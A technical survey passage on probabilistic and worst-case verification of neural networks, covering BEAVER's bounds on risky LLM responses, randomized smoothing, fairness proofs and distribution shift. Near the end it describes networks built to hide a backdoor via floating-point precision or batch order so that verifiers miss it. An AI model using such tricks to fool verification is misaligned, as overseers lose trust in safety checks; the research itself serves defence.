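A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, because it usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution that the network computes. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies branch and bound to the probability that a response sampled for a fixed prompt satisfies a property, such as containing no private email address. In PV and BaB-prob, the input is random instead, and the network always gives the same output for a given input.

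A branch in BEAVER is the beginning of a response. One run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, and the probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished text. When a response is complete, a fixed program called an oracle checks whether it satisfies the property. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses found to pass, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those found to fail.

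Suppose BEAVER has found two acceptable responses, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.10, and one violation, with probability 0.15. The remaining 0.40 belongs to unfinished texts, so the true probability of an acceptable response is between 0.45 and 0.85, which already proves that it is below 0.9. BEAVER doesn't need linear bounds like CROWN's, because each run of the model gives the next-token probabilities directly.

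Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on privacy, insecure code and toxicity. Each task used 300 prompts that combined ordinary benchmark requests with system prompts designed to provoke violations. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. For Llama-3.3-70B on the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. On the harder code task, between 40% and 54% of prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

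On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling baseline did, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the model. The baseline also gives guaranteed bounds, because it adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it has sampled. Ordinary sampling with a stated confidence is a stronger competitor. The budget of 2,500 runs allows at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens, enough to estimate the probability to within 15 percentage points at 95% confidence. BEAVER's average range for Llama on this task was 2.2% to 23.7%, after about 511 runs per prompt. For short responses, guaranteed bounds may therefore take no more runs than a rough estimate.

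Longer responses are much harder to verify. The toxicity and code tests stopped extending a text once its probability was at most 0.001. If a model chose evenly among ten options for each token, every text would reach this limit after three tokens, and all of the probability would remain undecided. BEAVER works best when most of the probability is concentrated in a few responses. To save memory, it also ignores the least likely 1% of continuations at each step and counts them as undecided. Over 32 tokens, this alone could leave about 27% of the probability undecided.

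The tests allowed at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. The guarantees apply only to the tested prompts and to sampling from the model's unmodified distribution. They also depend on the oracle, which for toxicity is another neural network that can misclassify a response.

To cover more than individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a larger collection and verify each one. They find with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection's privacy prompts are risky for every model. The verdict on each prompt is certain, but the percentage could be wrong because it comes from a sample.

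## How these guarantees compare with adversarial-robustness certificates

An adversarial-robustness certificate proves that no perturbation within a given distance of a given input changes the network's decision. It protects against an attacker who searches for the most harmful small change, for example to a photograph. In general, neither a certificate nor a probabilistic guarantee implies the other.

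### The two statements

Let c(x) be the class that a network assigns to the input x. A certificate with radius r for an input x₀ states that

c(x) = c(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ r.

The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is often Euclidean, which means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another common choice is the largest change to any single input. A probabilistic guarantee around the same x₀ states that

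P(c(X) = c(x₀)) ≥ η,

where X is a random input, such as x₀ plus noise.

A certificate immediately gives a lower bound on this probability, because the decision can only change if X falls outside the certified region:

P(c(X) = c(x₀)) ≥ P(‖X − x₀‖ ≤ r).

If X always stays inside the certified region, the probability is 1. But the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside that region, and noise can easily move an input out of it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 3,072 inputs moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. A certificate with a radius of 0.3 covers almost none of these noisy images, so the bound on the probability is practically 0.

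Training for certificates at one distance can make a network less robust at a larger one. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) trained a digit classifier to be certifiably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to random changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data.

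A probabilistic guarantee does not imply adversarial robustness. With a guaranteed probability of 0.999, the network may still fail on inputs with a total probability of 0.001, and an attacker needs only one of them. Even far smaller failure probabilities don't rule out an attack. Suppose that X is uniform over a cube around an image with 3,072 colour values. A cube half as wide fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. A network could fail everywhere in the smaller cube and still meet any realistic probability threshold.

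Let g be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Proving that P(g ≥ 0) is exactly 1, unlike proving a lower probability, shows that g is never negative where the input density is positive. This is because g is continuous in a ReLU network, so if it is negative at one input, it is also negative in a small region around that input, and this region has positive probability under any density that is positive there. If ties (g = 0) count as failures, a probability of 1 does not rule out failures, because they can be isolated points with probability zero, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. To prove a probability of 1, a verifier such as PV usually has to settle every box, as a worst-case verifier does.

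### Random noise and a deliberate attack

A linear classifier shows how much the two guarantees can differ. Let g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a unit vector, and let g(x₀) = 0.3. Then x₀ is at distance 0.3 from the decision boundary.

If Gaussian noise Z with standard deviation σ = 0.1 affects each input independently, g changes by w·Z. This is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, however many inputs there are. The noise causes an error if w·Z is below −0.3, which is three standard deviations, so

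P(error) = Φ(−3) ≈ 0.00135.

The classifier therefore withstands more than 99.8% of the noise. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving a distance of 0.3 straight towards it. The typical length of the noise is σ√n for n inputs, which gives the following comparison:

| Inputs | Typical noise length | Attack length | Attack as a share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 173% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 134% |
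| 784 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 11% |
| 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 5% |

The error probability is 0.00135 in every row. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the attacker changes each colour value by only 0.0054, little more than one brightness level in a normal image file. Random noise is much larger, but most of it cancels out or points along the boundary. Requiring a lower error probability doesn't close the gap, because even a probability of one in a billion requires a distance of only 0.6.

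Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this calculation to explain why attacks on image classifiers succeed with such small changes. For a linear classifier with an error rate μ under noise, the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. They compared this prediction with attacks on real networks and found that most images came close to it. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 turned a picture of a panda into a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The noise had a length of about 31. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it succeeded at a distance of just 0.024.

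Part of this result holds for every classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if noise causes errors with probability μ < ½, at least half of the noisy images are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A linear boundary is the best case for keeping errors far away. With σ = 0.1, keeping half of the noisy images at least 0.5 away from any error would require an error rate below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. The inequality applies to the noisy images, so the original image could be closer to an error or further away. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) gives a similar theorem for an artificial dataset, linking the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error.

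### What a worst-case verdict leaves out

A worst-case verifier reports "violated" for property φ₂ on two ACAS Xu networks, N4,9 and N5,8, although the violation rate of N5,8 is about 15 times that of N4,9.

Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in a self-driving car's path. Nobody is likely to train one that never makes a mistake, so a worst-case verifier would reject every candidate. The manufacturer would still have to decide whether any candidate is safe enough to use.

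The two kinds of search also stop at different times:

| | Adversarial-robustness certificate | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | an input and a radius | an input distribution and a threshold |
| The answer is "yes" once | every branch is safe | the safe branches have enough probability |
| The answer is "no" after | one counterexample | the unsafe branches have enough probability |
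| Hardness for ReLU networks | finding a violation is NP-complete | counting violations is #P-complete |

A probabilistic verifier can therefore leave some of the most difficult branches undecided, unless the true probability is very close to the threshold.

Worst-case verifiers such as α,β-CROWN have handled a wider range of networks than probabilistic verifiers. Wang and Tsiotras found in 2025 that BaB-prob's success rate on images fell quickly as networks became deeper. For CIFAR-10 networks with 32 channels in each convolutional layer, the better version of BaB-prob solved 97% of problems with two layers, 63% with three and 33% with four. PV handled up to 10,000 neurons, but with only four attributes, and Li and colleagues' 2026 tests used networks with at most nine inputs. These tests used different questions and time limits, so the comparison is only rough.

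### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a probability under noise into a worst-case certificate. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier that, for an input x, returns the class f most often assigns to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible certified radius for Gaussian noise.

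Suppose that there are two classes, A and B, and that f gives A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p > ½. The smoothed classifier then returns A. An attacker changes x to x + δ and succeeds if f no longer gives A to more than half of the noisy copies. The proof finds the classifier for which this attack works best, among all those with the same p:

1. Write a noisy copy as x + z. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ multiplies the probability density at this point by exp(δ·z/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)). The factor is larger for points further in the direction of δ.
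2. The attack therefore works best if f gives A to the points with the lowest values of δ·z. For any other region with probability p, exchanging some of its points for ones with a lower δ·z would reduce the probability of A after the attack. The worst case is a linear classifier that gives A whenever δ·z ≤ t.
3. Before the attack, δ·z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖. For the probability of A to be p, the limit must be t = σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p).
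4. After the attack, δ·z has mean ‖δ‖² and the same standard deviation. The probability of A is now Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
5. This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its decision for every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For the linear example with σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99865, the radius is 0.3, which equals the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and always certifies the full distance to its boundary.

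For other networks, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original f could have the same p and still fail in a tiny region next to x. Such a region does not change the smoothed classifier's majority vote because few noisy copies fall into it.

Computing p exactly is impractical for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

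Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reported that no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Their smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of test images, and 49% were both correct and certified for a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best certified share was 12%, and overall accuracy fell to 44%. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

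Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. Changing every colour value in a 224-by-224-pixel image by 8 levels moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 12, far more than these certificates cover. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to certify regions of other shapes, since noise of equal strength in all directions only yields Euclidean balls. An attacker can also exploit the sampling by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie, so that the classifier often declines to answer.

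A sound probabilistic verifier could in principle replace the sampling and remove the certificate's uncertainty. BaB-prob already bounds this kind of probability for two classes at a time, although its published tests also relied on samples. At the noise levels in those tests, the radius would be tiny. For the CIFAR-10 networks, it would be 0.0003 with a standard deviation of about 0.00017 and a probability of 95%.

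### The case for probabilistic robustness

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that real inputs usually come from a non-adversarial distribution, so worst-case robustness is stricter than necessary. Practical networks are also unlikely to satisfy it. Webb and colleagues add that most applications tolerate some risk, so a sufficiently low probability of failure is acceptable.

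This argument needs a way to measure very low probabilities. *RoMA* (2021) rejects plain sampling because harmful inputs are typically too rare. Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. Let s(x) be a score that is at least 0 when x violates the property. The method draws random inputs, keeps the 10% with the highest scores, copies them and moves each copy at random without letting its score drop below the lowest score kept. It then repeats the selection with this higher set of scores. Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.1, so nine rounds can reach a probability of one in a billion.

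In a test on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network, for which a formal verifier had already found the correct answers, the method found a violation for all 172 properties that had one, typically in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling missed eight of them after 10 billion samples and about 3 minutes. Any violation the method finds is real, but the estimated probability is less reliable. Cohen and colleagues decided against using the method because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee with a stated confidence.

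Adversarial training, the standard defence, shows a network the most harmful perturbations it can find for each example, which usually lowers accuracy on normal images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, attribute much of this loss to a few rare perturbations. They instead train networks to withstand all but a share ρ of random perturbations.

Their theory supports this for a simple problem with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier. Withstanding every perturbation of length up to ε lowers accuracy by an amount that does not vanish as the number of inputs, n, grows. For any fixed ρ above 0, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The reason is the same as for noise on a linear classifier. With 3,072 inputs, 99% of random perturbations move an image towards the boundary by less than about 4% of ε, so the classifier needs hardly any extra margin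 to withstand them.

The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, where each colour value can change by up to 8 brightness levels. The third column gives the share of images that a network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Normal images | At least 99% of perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
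| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The new method did best against random perturbations and lost almost no accuracy on normal images. Its lead over the best competitor in the third column was 5.7 percentage points, slightly less than the "more than six" in the paper. However, it gave no protection against the attack. Robey and colleagues also show that lowering ρ improves accuracy under attack but reduces it on normal images, so the trade-off returns as the requirement approaches the worst case.

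The third network is the better choice for someone worried about noise, because it gives up much less accuracy than the second. Someone worried about attackers would object that it loses so little accuracy because the 99% of perturbations it withstands exclude the ones an attacker would use.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the case for probabilistic robustness. The guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) observes that most research still concerns the worst case. *PRBench* (2025) provides a common benchmark, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the problem that the distribution of perturbations may be unknown. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) continues the work on training.

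### The case for certificates

An attacker doesn't draw inputs from the distribution in the specification. If a network fails with a probability of 0.1%, even an attacker who tries inputs at random will find a failure after 1,000 attempts on average. Marzari and colleagues ran an ACAS Xu network two million times per second, and at that rate a failure with a probability of one in a million takes about half a second to find. Attackers who know the network's weights can find failures much faster by following its gradient towards an error.

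Testing against known attacks isn't a reliable alternative to a proof. Cohen and colleagues point out that many defences seemed to work until other researchers designed stronger attacks. An adaptive attacker, who designs attacks around a known defence, can repeat this process indefinitely. A valid certificate covers every attack within the certified radius, including those not yet invented.

Webb and colleagues concede that if there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

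A robustness certificate helps only if the attacker has to stay within its radius. Turning 100 colour values from black to white, as a small sticker might, changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 10, more than three times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues list for ImageNet. Each certificate also covers only one input. The certified share of a test set estimates how often future images will have a certificate, but this estimate depends on the distribution of images.

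### Which threat each guarantee fits

Probabilistic guarantees suit harm that arises by chance, for example from sensor noise or an unusual combination of ordinary conditions. They also suit requirements about rates, such as demographic parity, which no certificate for a single applicant can establish. Individual fairness, however, compares the decisions for similar people and is closer to a worst-case property.

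Robustness certificates suit inputs that someone can manipulate within known limits, such as an image that an attacker may alter only slightly. If the network is too large for a sound verifier, smoothing can provide a certificate with a stated confidence, provided the user is willing to use the smoothed classifier and accept its lower accuracy and extra computation.

A collision-avoidance network may face both ordinary traffic and deliberate attacks. Pilots in ordinary traffic don't choose their course to exploit the network, so an upper bound on the probability that it violates a safety property is useful if the assumed distribution of encounters is realistic. The operator of a hostile drone, however, could steer towards the few situations in which the network fails. Only a worst-case proof that the safety property holds for all positions and speeds the drone can reach would rule this out.

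## What a fairness or safety proof assumes

A sound verifier's result is certain, but only for the network, input distribution and specification that the user supplies. In the drone example, a hostile pilot doesn't follow the assumed distribution, but these assumptions can also fail without an attacker.

### When the input distribution is wrong

The input distribution in a fairness proof is usually a model fitted to data. Boetius and colleagues, for example, fitted a Bayesian network to US census data. Such a model simplifies the population, which may also change after the data are collected. When Boetius and colleagues removed people with negative ages from FairSquare's old benchmark, PV's result for one network changed from proven fair to proven unfair.

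The total variation distance measures how much two distributions P and Q differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

δ(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

It is also the smallest share of one population that someone would have to replace to obtain the other. Suppose that P is the assumed distribution, Q is the true one, and the distance between them is at most τ. "The output is unsafe" is one of the events A, so

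P(unsafe) − τ ≤ Q(unsafe) ≤ P(unsafe) + τ.

PV proved that an ACAS Xu network violates property φ₂ on at most 1.75% of uniformly distributed inputs. If the real distribution differs from uniform by τ = 0.02, the true rate could be as high as 3.75%. The proof establishes a limit of 2% only if τ is at most 0.0025, and nothing guarantees that real encounters are this close to uniform. The problem is worse for rare failures, since a proved bound of one in a million rises to about 2% when τ = 0.02.

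For a fairness example, suppose a verifier has proved that a bank approves at least 45% of women and at most 55% of men. The ratio is at least 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, which passes a 0.8 parity test. If the true distribution of applicants within each group is up to 0.02 away from the model, the rates could be 0.43 and 0.57. The ratio is then about 0.75, which fails. A cautious user could instead ask the verifier to prove

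(rate for women − τ) / (rate for men + τ) ≥ 0.8.

PV's general form allows this specification. With bounds of 0.45 and 0.55, the proof succeeds only for τ up to about 0.0056.

This calculation needs the limit τ to hold within each group. A limit on the whole population is weaker, especially for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and the bank approves 45% of its members, then its approved members are 4.5% of all applicants. Replacing 2% of all applicants could swap approved members of the group for rejected ones, leaving approved members at 2.5% of all applicants. The group's approval rate would then fall from 45% to 25%.

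### Proofs that cover many distributions

A verifier can also prove that a property holds for every distribution in a set. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) defines probabilistic verification this way because the exact distribution of noise is usually unknown. The definition includes worst-case verification, since the set can contain, for each input in a region, a distribution that puts all its probability on that input. The property then has to hold for every input in the region.

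Users may know even less about how inputs depend on each other than about each input separately. Suppose two sensors each read too high 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both readings are too high 1% of the time. If the dependence is unknown, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, handle both kinds of uncertainty. They divide each input's range into intervals and give each interval a minimum and maximum probability. For the dependence, they set limits on the copula, a function that combines the separate distributions into a joint one. They then pass these limits through the network's layers. The resulting bounds on the probability of a safe output hold for every distribution that fits the user's information.

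The semidefinite programming method of Fazlyab and colleagues covers every distribution with a given mean and covariance. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends it to account for the severity of violations. CVaR (conditional value-at-risk) is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases, such as the worst 5%.

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds a classifier's average loss, such as its error rate, on any population that is within a Hellinger distance ρ of the training distribution and in which each outcome is as common in one group as in any other. The total variation distance is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance.

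In the simpler of their two settings, only the sizes of the groups and the frequencies of the outcomes change. Suppose that a classifier has an error rate of 5% for a group with 80% of the population and 20% for the remaining group, whatever the true outcome, and that outcomes are equally common in both groups. The overall error rate is 8%. If the smaller group's share changes from 0.2 to k, the distance condition becomes

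√(0.8·(1 − k)) + √(0.2·k) ≥ 1 − ρ².

For ρ = 0.1, this allows k to rise to about 0.32, so the certified error rate is 9.9%. The calculation needs only the size and error rate of each subgroup, so it works for a network of any size. In practice, both are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. Kang and colleagues compared their certificates with the losses on 30,000 randomly generated populations for each setting. The certificates were tight in the simpler setting but looser when the people within each subgroup could also change.

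Total variation and Hellinger distances ignore how far inputs move. If every salary in a dataset of whole-dollar amounts rose by 50 cents, both distances would be 1, their maximum, although hardly any decision would change. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that people's data must move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, it is 50 cents.

In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) use this distance to bound the largest difference in treatment between groups over all nearby populations. They do this partly because fairness measurements are unstable. When they repeatedly drew 1,000 records from standard datasets, the measured fairness of a fixed classifier varied widely on some of them. Their method lets people's other attributes change but keeps group sizes and outcome frequencies fixed, whereas the simpler setting of Kang and colleagues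 does the reverse.

All these methods still depend on the user's choice of set or distance. Past data can't establish how far a future population will move.

### What demographic parity leaves out

Demographic parity compares approval rates without considering whether the decisions were right. In this invented example, a bank has 100 applicants from each group:

| Approved applicants | Group A | Group B |
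|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Would default | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The parity ratio is 1, although the bank rejects most of the reliable applicants in group B and lends to others in the group who can't repay.

Equalised odds would reveal this. It requires similar approval rates for the two groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. If Y is the true outcome and G is the group, the condition is

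|P(yes | Y = y, G = A) − P(yes | Y = y, G = B)| ≤ ε for both values of y.

Both differences in the example are 80 percentage points. But equalised odds can conflict with parity. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, a bank that approves exactly those people satisfies equalised odds perfectly, yet its parity ratio is only 0.5. Kang and colleagues note that a classifier can satisfy both criteria perfectly when outcomes are equally common in the two groups.

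A proof of equalised odds needs a joint model of inputs and outcomes, because

P(yes | Y = 1, G = A) = P(yes and Y = 1 and G = A) / P(Y = 1 and G = A).

There are four such rates, so the verifier has to bound eight probabilities. PV's general form can express this if the user adds Y as an input that the network ignores. Finding a realistic distribution for Y is harder. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and records of past outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. The FairSquare benchmark needs no outcome data because it treats everyone aged 18 or over as qualified, but age is a poor substitute for actual outcomes.

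### Fairness for individuals

A network can satisfy group fairness conditions and still treat similar people differently. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. A strict form, dependency fairness, requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. A single such pair with different decisions violates dependency fairness, so it is a worst-case property and needs no input distribution.

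Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, check individual fairness with an SMT solver. Their tool divides the input space into parts. For each part, it simplifies the network and either proves it fair there or returns a counterexample. They tested the tool on 25 real-world networks from four sources. *FairQuant* (2024) describes a tool that refines symbolic bounds step by step. It certifies fairness and also computes the percentages of inputs for which it has proved the network fair or unfair. If every possible input counts equally, these percentages give unusual people as much weight as typical ones.

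Boetius and colleagues object that a developer can satisfy dependency fairness trivially by withholding the protected attribute from the network. The toy hiring program of Albarghouthi and colleagues does not take an applicant's ethnicity as input, so it satisfies dependency fairness even though it hires minority applicants at about half the rate of other applicants. Boetius and colleagues therefore consider dependency fairness insufficient and add that withholding the attribute can even be harmful.

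A fairness condition can still be useful even if it is insufficient. Demographic parity also has trivial solutions, such as approving everyone or holding a lottery. Dependency fairness detects a problem that parity can miss, for example when a network rejects a woman it would have approved as a man but keeps approval rates equal by approving another woman. This matters whenever the protected attribute is an input, as it is in all the MiniACSIncome networks.

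The objection is stronger when the network doesn't receive the attribute, because a proof of dependency fairness then adds nothing. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that laws and policies may require withholding the attribute, and mention the European Union's data protection rules and US employment law.

A broader specification could also let the two people's other attributes differ slightly. Withholding sex or race from the network would then no longer be enough to satisfy it. However, no network with continuous inputs that approves some people and rejects others can satisfy this specification everywhere, because two almost identical people on opposite sides of its decision boundary receive different decisions. The percentage of inputs proved fair is therefore more informative than a yes or no.

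### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Justice, adopted in 1978. Under Section 4D, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

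Passing this test did not settle whether a procedure was legal. Under the same section, smaller differences could still be adverse impact if they were both statistically and practically significant. If an employer selects 42.5% of 10,000 women and 50% of 10,000 men, the ratio is 0.85, but the difference is more than ten times its standard error. An employer whose procedure failed the test could still defend it by showing that it was related to the job.

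The usual parity formula also differs from the guidelines because its advantaged group is fixed in advance. If that group is men, a network that approves 60% of women and 40% of men passes with a ratio of 1.5. The guidelines compare every group with the one that has the highest rate, which gives a ratio of two-thirds for the same network. The guidelines also concern employment, while many fairness verification examples concern credit. A verifier can prove what the ratio is under a population model, but lawfulness depends on facts that are not in the specification.

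### Rounding errors and deployed networks

PV's soundness proof leaves out rounding errors, which can make a bound wrong when a computer adds the probabilities of many boxes. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the lower bound is 0.6 and the next box has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁸, the computer rounds the sum up, so the bound rises by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. After a million such boxes, the bound is about 0.66 when it should be 0.64, so it could exceed the true probability. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error from a million additions is below 10⁻¹⁰. A verifier can make the sums sound by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

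Rounding also affects the bounds on the network's output. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may prove a property of the wrong function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the network as a formula on real numbers from the network that a computer runs. The computer's results depend on the precision and order of the calculations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly.

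They used this sum to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. All the verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the backdoor. The order of additions can have the same effect. Another of their networks was 0.11% accurate when a GPU processed images one at a time, but 98.11% accurate when the same software processed ten at once. Every verifier detected that backdoor, but all missed a harder version. None of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size they tested triggered this harder version.

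Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive verifiers, so the results do not show that ordinary networks change this much. If rounding changes a network's score g by at most e, it can change the decision only where |g| ≤ e. For a safety proof, the user can account for this by counting an output as safe only if g ≥ e. But someone has to establish e for the deployed system, and a backdoor can make e very large. PV also relies on CROWN, so it could in principle prove a low violation rate for a network that fails on almost every input after deployment.

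Verifying the formula in exact arithmetic wouldn't solve this problem. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be sound for a deployed network if the deployment always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. As an alternative, they mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors.

### From one decision to a whole flight

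A violation rate concerns a single run of a network, but a collision-avoidance system gives advice repeatedly during an encounter. Suppose that it makes 60 decisions and that each has a 1.43% chance of violating a safety property. If the violations are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0143)⁶⁰ ≈ 58%.

But consecutive situations are similar, so the violations are unlikely to be independent. Given only the rate for one decision, the chance of at least one violation in an encounter could be anywhere from 1.43%, if the violations all occur in the same encounters, to about 86% (60 × 1.43%), if no two occur in the same encounter.

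The calculation also assumes that every decision has the same violation rate. In a real encounter, the advice changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next inputs. Even if the first input follows the distribution in the proof, later ones may not. ACAS Xu also switches between its 45 networks, partly based on the previous advice, so a proof about one network may cover only part of an encounter.

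A violation does not always cause a collision. The next piece of advice may correct it, or it may be acceptable behaviour, like the φ₂ violations that Katz and colleagues found. But a series of outputs that are each acceptable can still be dangerous, for example if the system alternates between left and right turns. To bound the probability of a collision, a verifier also needs a model of how the aircraft move and respond to advice.

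Some methods analyse behaviour over time. Tran's work on ProbStar does this for a car that follows another, and Kishida applies her method to control systems in which a network's outputs affect its later inputs. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) uses data to estimate a set of likely states for each time step and bounds the probability that a trajectory leaves these sets.

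That bound also covers distributions within a Wasserstein distance μ of the original one, but it then needs an extra term that depends on μ/r, where r is the size of the perturbations that the sets already allow for. By Markov's inequality, if trajectories move by μ on average, at most a fraction μ/r of them can move by r or more. For μ = 0.01 and r = 0.5, this is 2%. The guarantee applies to the entire trajectory, but a safety proof also has to show that the estimated sets contain no collisions.
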